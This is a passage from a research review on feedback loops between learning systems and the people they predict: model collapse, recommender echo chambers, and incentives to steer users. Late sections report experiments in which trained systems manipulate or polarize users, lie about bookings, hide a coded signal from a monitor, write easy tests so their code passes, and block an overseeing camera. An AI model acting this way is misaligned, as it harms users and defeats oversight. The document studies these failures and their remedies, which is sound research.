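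The paper proves that a mix of groups is never stable when the learner always finds the most accurate model available. For any one model, average accuracy plotted against the groups' shares of the population is a straight line. The best accuracy available at each mix is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. The groups' growth moves the population along this curve toward higher accuracy, and the peaks of a convex curve are at its ends, where only one group remains.

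The imperfections of real learners can let groups coexist. A mix of two groups is stable if whichever group grows beyond its share in that mix is then served less accurately than the other. For example, a model that memorizes its training data also memorizes wrong labels. If each group's most common classes have many wrong labels, a group that grows adds more of these errors to the classes most of its members belong to, which lowers the model's accuracy more for that group than for the other.

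An experiment with handwritten digits produced this effect. One group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd, and 20% of the labels in each group's common classes were wrong. Training a neural network on different mixes of the two groups revealed only one stable mix. At that mix, the network's accuracy was 80.4%, and the wrong labels limited the highest possible accuracy to 84%.

If a learner knows who belongs to which group, it can stabilize a mix of groups by overcorrecting. Suppose the target is 50/50 and the current split is 60/40. The learner trains as if the split were 40/60, weighting examples from the larger group by 0.67 and those from the smaller group by 1.5. (The paper prints the inverse of these weights.) The smaller group then gets better predictions and grows back. In an experiment with ordinary and mirrored photographs, accuracy was 93.5% with an even mix and 92.6%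 when only one group remained, but the even mix was unstable without this correction. The experiment measured accuracy on trained networks and simulated the growth of the groups.

### Recommendations that change tastes

A recommender learns from clicks, and people may come to like what it shows them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates two effects that often occur together. In a filter bubble, the system shows a narrow selection, while in an echo chamber, seeing an item repeatedly changes the user's interest in it.

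In their simplest model, each showing changes a user's interest μ in an item to

(1 + k)μ + b.

This is the scalar loop again, with multiplier 1 + k. Interest settles at its balance point if k is between −2 and 0 and moves further and further from it if k is above 0. With k = 0.05, the distance doubles about every 14 showings.

Jiang and colleagues also study interest that changes partly at random. They prove that it eventually exceeds any limit and stays beyond it if each change is bounded and extreme interests become more extreme by at least some fixed amount on average. Under weaker conditions, they prove only weak degeneracy, meaning that interest eventually exceeds any limit but may fall back. Weak degeneracy is little evidence of an echo chamber, because stable tastes with random noise also meet the definition. For instance, if a user's interest halves each round and then changes by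 a normally distributed amount, it stays near zero most of the time but still eventually exceeds any limit.

When an item's dynamics are unstable, the recommender controls only how often it shows the item. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, of which the system showed five at a time. A click changed interest in an item by a fixed amount, and a showing without a click changed it by the same amount in the other direction. Within 5,000 steps, every recommender narrowed its selection to about five items, except one that chose at random. (The paper says that interest in every item runs away in this simulation. That is true only for items where a click raises interest, because otherwise interest drifts back towards zero.)

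The main remedies for runaway feedback are random exploration and a steady supply of new items. For recommenders that explore, a larger but fixed catalog only delays the problem. If the number of items grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, the system can limit how often it shows each one. Exploration can also make the problem worse. Adding a little noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests exactly sped up the runaway feedback, because the noise helped the recommender find items whose appeal grew faster.

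Field evidence was mixed when Jiang and colleagues wrote. They cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which both the recommendations and the films people chose became less varied over time. They also cite several studies of online news that found evidence against echo chambers or filter bubbles, and a Facebook study in which users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm. Researchers cannot distinguish a change in taste from a change in what the system offers using click records alone, because they cannot observe interest directly.

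*Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticizes the assumption that users and items are independent, because many recommenders work by using similarities between them. It also describes a later model by Kalimeris and colleagues, which is used to find a fixed point where recommendations no longer change preferences. Recommendations can shift tastes even when the system isn't designed to do so.

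### Models that label their own training data

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) considered a dataset that grows each round by m examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the current model. For example, some people tag their photos by hand while others accept the model's tags, and the developer later trains on both.

Their stability condition depends on calibration. Suppose the model's labels differ from its training data by at most δ in some statistic, such as the share of nurses among pictures of healthcare workers. The difference from the human labels then never exceeds

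((m + k)/m) × δ.

To see why, suppose the data have settled at a distance x from the human labels. The model's labels are then up to x + δ away from the human labels, and they make up k/(m + k) of the new data. In the worst case, the data stay there only if x = k(x + δ)/(m + k), which gives x = kδ/m. Adding the model's own error of δ gives the bound. Feedback can at most double the initial error if half of the new labels come from the model, and at most multiply it by five if 80% do. Without any new human labels, the bound is infinite.

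The way a model chooses its labels affects δ. Suppose two thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable pictures are nurses and the rest are doctors. A model that picks the more likely label labels them all as nurses. If 80% of the labels come from this model, the share of nurses in the data approaches 93%. A model that samples its labels in proportion to the data keeps the share at two thirds, but it is right only 56% of the time instead of 67%.

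Taori and Hashimoto tested this by repeatedly training models with simulated feedback. In an image dataset where half of the pictures showed dogs, the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the labels. Image classifiers that fit their training data exactly often behave like samplers, which may explain the stability. Results were much worse for a task that included labeling people's gender in pictures of activities such as cooking. In the categories they tracked, women made up about 70% of the data, but the initial model predicted women 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds. The bound did not rule out such an increase, since five times the initial error of 20 points is 100 points.

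They also retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own sentence completions. When the model sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound. The estimate of δ from the initial model's error was too low, and this search method was not guaranteed to stay calibrated.

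### The dispute over model collapse

Model collapse is the deterioration of generative models that train on the output of earlier ones. Whether it happens depends partly on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error stayed bounded.

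Collapse is clearest when all the data is replaced in every generation. Suppose each model estimates the mean and variance of a normal distribution from 100 samples drawn from the previous model. The expected squared error of the mean then grows by 1% of the original variance every generation, without limit. In a typical run, the variance halves about every 70 generations, so the mean eventually almost stops moving, although Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the growing error to the mean wandering away from its true value. The expected error keeps growing because of rare runs in which the variance becomes very large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what is likely in a single run, since a developer normally trains a large model only once.

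Keeping the old data prevents this kind of divergence, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give exact limits for the normal distribution. If a model starts with real data and then adds only generated data, the expected squared error of its mean stays between one and two times the initial error. The outcome therefore depends on whether models keep the original data and on what counts as collapse, so it can be misleading to say, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) does, that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data.

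Turgeman and Tirer also let new real data arrive without a label that distinguishes them from generated data. Suppose a developer has N samples and adds n more, of which a share α is generated. The generated samples repeat the current error on average and the real ones do not, so the inherited error is multiplied by

1 − (1 − α)n/(N + n).

The error goes to zero if and only if the terms (1 − α)n/(N + n) add up to infinity over all rounds. Any fixed, nonzero share of real data is enough. With batches of equal size, the error still goes to zero if the real share shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the round, but not if it shrinks like 1/√t.

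However, convergence can be extremely slow when more than half of each new batch is generated, because inherited errors then shrink more slowly than sampling noise and determine the speed. When less than half is generated, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/N, as it does with purely real data.

| Generated share of each batch | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
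| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | Impossible |

These are long-run rates. In a simulation with a generated share of 90%, the error first rose by 25% before it began to fall.

The best correction would be to identify the generated data and remove them, but reliable detection remains an open problem. With a million samples and a generated share of 90 to 95%, perfect detection would make the estimate as accurate as having about 1,000 times as much real data would.

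Turgeman and Tirer prove their results only for normal distributions, but they also trained a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, over several generations. Image quality stayed above its initial level whenever each batch included some real images. When a large share of the images were generated, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple language model, which can recover the true distribution if enough real data keep arriving.

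A more pessimistic result seems to conflict with Turgeman and Tirer's. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The results probably differ because the generator improves in only one of the settings. If the synthetic data always come from the same flawed model, adding more cannot remove that model's errors. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, each new generator learns from additional real data, so the generated samples improve too.

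As of 2026, theory supports the view that developers can avoid unbounded deterioration by keeping old data and adding real data, but it does not show that generated data are harmless. Schaeffer and colleagues think the threat of collapse is overstated, but they warn that models may lose rare kinds of data.

Field data show how much generated text could enter the loop. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detection errors. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. A 24% share is below the 50% threshold, but the threshold applies to newly added data, where the share is probably higher than among all pages. Developers also filter what they collect, so the share in their training data may be quite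 different.

The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked ones, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. If the least linked sites hold much of the web's rare material, that material may be the most exposed to the loop.

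## Does accounting for one's own influence amount to planning?

The self-reinforcing loops described so far can occur even if the learner doesn't look ahead. For example, a recommender that only follows a user's latest clicks can change what the user likes. A learner that accounts for its own influence could choose a model because of the population that model will produce. Whether that amounts to planning depends on how much of the future the learner's objective covers and on whether training can find choices whose benefits come later.

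### The population as a state

Performative prediction without memory is a Markov decision process in which the state hardly matters, because the population reacts only to the current model. In stateful prediction, the state is the population's current distribution, d, and it matters because deploying the model θ moves the population to Tr(d; θ), which depends on d as well as θ. The action is still the model, and the reward is still minus the model's average loss.

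Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this mapping, although they give the loss itself as the reward, which a reinforcement learner would then try to increase.

The transition can be deterministic even if individuals move at random, because the state records only the share of people of each type. *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (2026) uses the same construction. It cites a proof by Adelman and Olivares-Nadal that an ordinary MDP and its population version have the same discounted optimum, under mild assumptions. So if people respond independently, a learner can plan for one person at a time and make the same choices as if it planned for everyone at once. This shortcut fails when one person's response depends on what others do, a case that transition maps also cover.

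An MDP describes the environment, and a learner inside one may still ignore the future. What it does depends on its objective.

### Four objectives

Let R(θ; d) be the average loss of model θ on distribution d. The table shows four things a learner could minimise.

| Objective | Loss | What the learner must know about the response | Steering it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the current data | R(θ; dₜ₋₁) | Nothing | None |
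| Count the immediate effect | R(θ; Tr(dₜ₋₁; θ)) | How today's population would react to each model | Any that pays off within the round |
| Long-run loss of one fixed model | R(θ; D∞(θ)) | Where the population settles under each model | Any that lowers the final loss, whatever it costs on the way |
| Discounted loss along the path | Σ γᵗR(θₜ; dₜ) | How every population it might pass through would react | Any whose later gains outweigh its cost |

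A learner is rewarded for steering even if it counts only its immediate effect on the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, like *Performative Power* (2022), separate steering from learning by splitting a new model's loss into its loss on the old data and the change in that loss as the data move. In the earlier loan example, moving from the stable θ = 0.25 to the optimal θ = 1/3 raises the loss on the old applicants from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The applicants' reaction then lowers it by 0.0111, to 0.1833, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

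The lender has to predict the reaction to find that improvement without trying the model. It can record its past scores and use them as an extra input when predicting outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this can recover the effect of a score if the lender randomised its scores or used only a few distinct values. The guarantees for this method fail if the score is a continuous, deterministic function of the applicant's features.

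Long-run optimality, defined earlier, uses the long-run objective. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also looks for a single decision with the best steady state, and contrasts this with minimising a cumulative cost through a policy that responds to the current state.

The discounted objective requires such a policy. It has the same form as the control problem in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (2026), where a controller moves a distribution towards a target the designer has chosen and incurs a penalty each period for the distribution's distance from that target. A learner that minimises discounted prediction loss has no stated target, but it will move people towards states where they are easier to predict if the move adds little enough loss.

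When γ = 0, the discounted objective reduces to the loss in the next round, which is the immediate objective. A learner that counts only its immediate effect therefore solves the planner's problem with no weight on later rounds.

### A push that pays off later

Suppose a recommender correctly predicts a user's choices 60% of the time while the user is in state A. It can show the user a burst of unusual recommendations, which lowers accuracy to 50% for one step and moves the user permanently to state B, where accuracy is 90%.

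A learner that values only the present does not push, because the push costs it 10 percentage points now. With discount factor γ, the two options are worth

- 0.6/(1 − γ) without the push, and
- 0.5 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ) with it.

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that pushing is better when 0.5 + 0.4γ > 0.6, or γ > 0.25. At γ = 0.9, the value is 8.6 with pushing and 6 without.

The push is always better under the long-run objective, because accuracy settles at 90% instead of 60% and the step in between doesn't count. It would still be better if accuracy first fell to zero for a hundred steps, but a learner with γ = 0.9 would not push in that case.

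These results depend on users staying. If a share q of users leaves at each step and new users in state A replace them, the discounted learner pushes only when γ(1 − q) > 0.25. A model that pushes everyone in state A has a long-run accuracy of 0.9 − 0.4q, which exceeds 60% only if q is below 75%. High turnover can therefore remove the reward for steering even under the long-run objective.

The numbers don't show whether the push is good for the user. The learner would make the same choice whether state B were a settled interest in classical music or a compulsive gambling habit.

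### The argument from anticipation to planning

The argument that a learner which anticipates its influence will become a planner has three premises:

- The objective includes future states of the population.
- The learner can affect those states.
- Training can find the actions that do so profitably.

Steering must also gain the learner more than it loses. When γ = 0.1 in the example, the objective includes future outcomes and the learner can change them, but the best policy is still not to push.

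The main objection to the premise about the objective is that many learners that account for their influence look only one round ahead. For instance, the influence term in the gradient of the performative risk includes only the population's reaction to the current model. In the example, a one-step correction would count the 10-point loss but not the gain.

How short-sighted this is depends on the length of a round. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the distribution map describes the population after an unspecified wait, which could be hours for traffic and years for loan applicants. If one round covers two steps of the example, pushing gives an average accuracy of 70%, compared with 60% without it, so a learner that looks one round ahead would push.

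Developers can also make future accuracy matter through how they choose between models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add that choosing among saved versions of a model by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer outcomes. A developer who compared two versions of the recommender over two steps would keep the one that pushes, even if the training loss did not depend on the future.

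Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, in which developers train and select each model using only a fixed dataset. Outcomes after deployment can enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. This removes the reward for steering within each run. But a series of such runs is still repeated retraining, so it could drift or reinforce itself.

A predictor can also steer outcomes without planning. Suppose that announcing a 50% chance of a bank run makes the chance 50%, and announcing 95% makes it 95%. Both forecasts are correct, but their expected squared errors are 0.25 and 0.0475. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that a predictor scored on what happens can lower its loss by picking among such self-fulfilling answers. The paper proposes reporting a set of values instead of picking one. Bengio and colleagues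 would instead leave the choice to explicit, audited rules outside the predictor.

The premise that the learner can affect the future is false for a learner with too little influence. *Performative Power* measures a firm's influence as the largest average change in people's data that any action available to the firm could cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the gain from steering is at most a constant times this quantity, so a firm with no such power can only learn. This objection is stronger for a small lender than for a dominant platform. But if the population has memory, measuring a firm's power over a short period can understate it.

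The hardest premise to judge is whether training can find the profitable actions. Brown and colleagues note that repeated retraining only exploits what has already been learned and never explores. In the example, retraining would never push a user, so it would never collect data on what happens after a push. Even if an accidental push moved someone to state B, retraining would only fit the new data and would not attribute the higher accuracy to the push.

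A learner can overcome this obstacle by trying different actions and tracking their later results, as the performative policy gradient and the trial deployments described earlier do. It could also compare actions without trying them if it had a good enough model of people. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a predictor could exploit its influence if it searches over predictions and compares their expected scores, whether its designers built in the search or it emerged in training.

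The argument is therefore sound for a learner with a long horizon, real influence and a way to discover delayed effects. It doesn't apply to every method that corrects for performativity, and ordinary retraining lacks both the long-term objective and the exploration needed to discover delayed effects.

### Steering as an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to check an objective for this problem before anyone trains a learner on it. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the learner's decision, for its utility and for other variables, and with arrows for causal effects. (A whole policy can count as a single decision.) The diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs

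decision → X → utility.

The formal test takes an optimal decision and replaces only its effect on X with the effect another decision would have had. If this changes the expected utility for every optimal policy, the incentive is present. In the example, the path through the user's future state exists for any γ above 0. At γ = 0.1, the best policy is worth 0.67, but it would be worth 0.70 if the user moved to B without a push. The incentive is therefore present even though the learner doesn't push. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is or which of two incentives prevails.

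Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an incentive for a behavior from the learner's response to it. They call the incentive present if the behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would acquire the behavior more often than by chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. When a recommender optimizes only today's accuracy, an incentive for behavior that would improve its yearly results can stay hidden. The paper's experiments suggest that changing the training method alone can reveal such an incentive.

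Everitt and colleagues suggest removing a recommender's incentive to influence a user's opinions by rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts, instead of the real ones. The separate model has to describe the user's original opinions, or earlier recommendations will still affect the reward.

### Steering as a capability

A learner may know how to steer its environment without having any reason to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, one can recover a model of how its environment changes from its choices. If the agent handles goals with up to 101 successive parts and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, one can determine any transition probability of ½ to within about 0.075. If an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, one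 can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

These theorems make it likely that a capable general agent has much of the knowledge it would need to steer people, at least if people are part of the environment in which it is competent. We can conclude much less from them about a credit model trained on a single loss. They also don't show that an agent will use this knowledge to steer people, since that depends on its objective.

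### Steering as a side effect

Much of a learner's influence may be neither planned nor rewarded. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares a recommender that matches users' current opinions with one that plans around how those opinions will change. Both recommenders show every user an item with the same position between 0 and 1, and engagement falls with the squared distance between that position and each user's opinion.

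A small version of their model has two users who don't influence each other. User 1 starts at 0 and ends up 20% of the way to the recommended position. User 2 starts at 1 and ends up 60% of the way.

| Recommender | Position shown | User 1 | User 2 | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the current average opinion | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.142 |
| Minimises the long-run distance | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.128 |

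The planner moves its position towards user 1, who is harder to persuade, which also moves user 2 in that direction. A recommender that only matches opinions already moves user 2 from 1 to 0.60, so the incentive to steer accounts for only the last 0.08 of user 2's movement. By always showing position 0, the recommender could have moved user 2 as far as 0.40. This limit measures the recommender's capability to move user 2.

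The matching recommender needs only current opinions, while the planner also needs information on how stubborn each user is and who influences whom. Sprenger and colleagues describe this level of knowledge as unattainable in practice.

Removing the incentive therefore solves only part of the problem. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train a learner as if a delicate part of the environment, such as a user's preferences, developed independently of its actions. In the push example, this means scoring both options as if the user stayed in state A. Pushing then loses 10 points and gains nothing, so the learner doesn't push at any γ. If the user later moves to B for another reason, the learner can still adapt and predict with 90% accuracy.

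However, a designer generally cannot identify these path-specific effects over more than one step from experiments alone, and so needs a simulation or further assumptions. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever they see, the method slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. Preferences drifted even when the system chose topics at random.

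## Do trained systems learn to steer the people they predict?

Krueger and colleagues built small tests to see which training methods lead learners to act on an incentive to steer. Later researchers ran similar experiments on recommenders and chatbots. Nearly all of this work used simulated people, so it shows what training can produce, but not how often deployed systems steer anyone.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

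In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Krueger and colleagues made a learner play against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so it increases total discounted reward only if the discount factor γ is above ½. The researchers set γ to 0, so only the current reward counts and the learner should always defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test. Cooperation represents steering because the learner gives up current reward to change the state it will face next.

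Learners that used an ordinary policy gradient almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent selection, learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still trained with γ = 0.

Population-based training had the same effect even when it selected after every round, using only that round's reward. The effect therefore doesn't require an outer loop that evaluates learners over a longer period than they evaluate themselves. For example, suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, and one of them switches to defecting. It earns ½ in the first round, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. The copy also earns ½ at first, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. After that, both defectors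 earn −½ because they defected in the previous round, while the cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop gradually replaces the defectors. This process favors cooperators without looking ahead, because a learner's reward depends partly on what the same policy did in the previous round.

The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, so a Q-learner that rarely changes its action mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which earns 0, with defecting after defection, which earns −½. In 10 of 30 runs with γ = 0, the learner kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when the researchers set the starting state to cooperation and gave the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. The failure is somewhat contrived, but it shows that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted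 behavior.

A second test used a plain prediction task, in which the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0. If its prediction for one of them is above 0.5, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round and so easy to predict. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, while learners under population-based training often did.

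### Swapping environments between learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment each round. If a learner cooperates, the rival that takes its place gets the benefit, and the outer loop credits that rival. There must be more copies than rounds between selections, or a learner could return to an earlier copy in time to benefit from its own cooperation.

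In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also prevented the failures of Q-learning.

It did not work in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. The researchers ran 20 recommenders and applied the outer loop every ten rounds, judging each recommender by its accuracy. This selection made accuracy rise faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests moved further overall. After a few hundred rounds, one type of user usually dominated.

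Drift alone is weak evidence of steering, because an accurate recommender changes users' tastes in this simulation whatever its incentives. To account for this, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection caused more drift than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only the more accurate recommenders responded to the incentive to steer. The result is harder to interpret than the one from the prisoner's dilemma, where only that incentive favors cooperation.

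Swapping probably failed because each recommender changed the users in its own copy of the environment, so the best recommendations in one copy were no longer the best in the next. Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and found that swapping at first slowed both learning and the drift in users' tastes. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and tastes eventually drifted further than they did without swapping.

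### Recommenders that plan ahead

Krueger and colleagues studied learners that were supposed to be short-sighted. Many newer recommenders instead use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, which gives them an open incentive to change their users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a simple recommender of this kind would act on that incentive. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it behaves differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations could not change preferences.

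The recommender shows a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Every right-wing article shown makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies field findings that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

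The Q-learner learned a three-phase strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, including some who were not in its training. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarize.

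Suppose, for illustration, that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the left-wing user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. Showing those eight and then 22 left-wing articles would get about 17.3 clicks, compared with 12 for 30 left-wing articles. A recommender that counted only the next click would never show a right-wing article to a user it had identified as left-wing.

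Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simpler recommender that picked the first ten articles at random and then recommended only the source with the most clicks. Its reward was about as high as the Q-learner's. They take this as a sign that training can produce a system that steers users even when less harmful policies do nearly as well. However, the random phase also shows users some opposing articles, so part of the simpler recommender's reward may come from the same polarization.

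*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting such changes before deployment. The method trains a model on past recommendations and clicks, uses it to infer users' preferences, and simulates how a new recommender would change them. It then scores the items users choose by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalized recommender maximises the sum of the three scores.

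| Recommender | Actual preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, which is partly to be expected because it was trained on total engagement. It did this by moving users to tastes that were easier to satisfy. The items they ended up choosing were worth nothing to them by their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%, to slightly below that of the short-sighted recommender.

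These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the recommender trained only on the learned model of them, its total was still 15.52, so the method can work without knowing how preferences really change. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It ranked them correctly, but it gave one unpenalized recommender a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The researchers had also designed the simulated users so that a recommender would gain by steering them, which may not be true of a given real platform.

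### Chatbots trained on user ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same question in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models simulated the users and gave the ratings.

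Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of retraining. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted to hear that. It learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded. In political conversations, it came to agree with even the most extreme views. The chatbot can earn good ratings in these ways by pleasing or deceiving users, without changing the users themselves.

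Another setting is closer to steering. Simulated users asked a chatbot whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the conversation after making their choice. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This change in their behavior raised the chatbot's ratings. However, the simulation assumed that users would enjoy the harmful choice, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

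When only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful advice, the chatbot also learned to identify them from their background descriptions, giving them harmful advice and everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model. A company that relied on such tests, or on average behavior across users, could miss the problem.

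Two remedies did less than the researchers had expected. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, this filtering led the chatbot to stop lying and start talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

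Williams and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a study with real people. In that study, from the same year, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach language models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers are right. This makes the simulated deception more believable, but misjudging an answer is a much smaller effect than changing one's behavior or tastes.

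### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a short horizon, but it gives up the benefits of planning further ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less. A recommender with a short horizon always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because the later loss outweighs the gain. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

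The chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training on conversations of only one or two turns was enough to produce manipulation. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the harm noticeably worse. A short horizon can therefore remove the reward for slow steering but leave the reward for quick manipulation in place.

Path-specific objectives, described earlier, ignore a learner's effect on something the designer wants to protect, such as users' preferences. The designer therefore has to supply preferences that the learner hasn't influenced. In their rerun of the recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues tried keeping the initial preferences, simulating preferences under random recommendations, and assuming that each user's favorite topic slowly gains appeal. All three methods reduced preference drift by similar amounts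 without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The mix of users kept changing as fast as before because the designers had not chosen to protect it.

A system that avoids steering gives up more when steering would bring a large reward. In another of their examples, a robot can take a long path to an ice-cream cone and earn a reward of 1, or push a person into a river, take the short path and earn 10. With a path-specific objective, the robot scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one and gives up 9. That is clearly the right choice here, but a company might soon stop using a recommender that gave up the same share of its income.

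*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a short horizon with an overseer who looks ahead. At each step, the learner maximises its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, but receives no credit for later rewards. In the earlier push example, the learner would push a user only if the overseer's approval made up for the initial loss of accuracy, however much accuracy the push would bring later.

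They tested the idea on loan decisions, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented applicants. The model first rewrites an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to describe applicants of some nationalities more favorably in the first step and to base its decision on that tone in the second. This model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

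In this experiment the model learned to influence its own later input, not a person. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but escaping that penalty was not why the model learned the hidden code. The model still hid the information when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality.

MONA also worked in a programming task, where ordinary training taught a model to write tests that were too easy and then pass them. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. In a small grid world, agents were rewarded for pushing boxes into a hole, but a camera ended the game once it saw one box go in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera and push in a second box.

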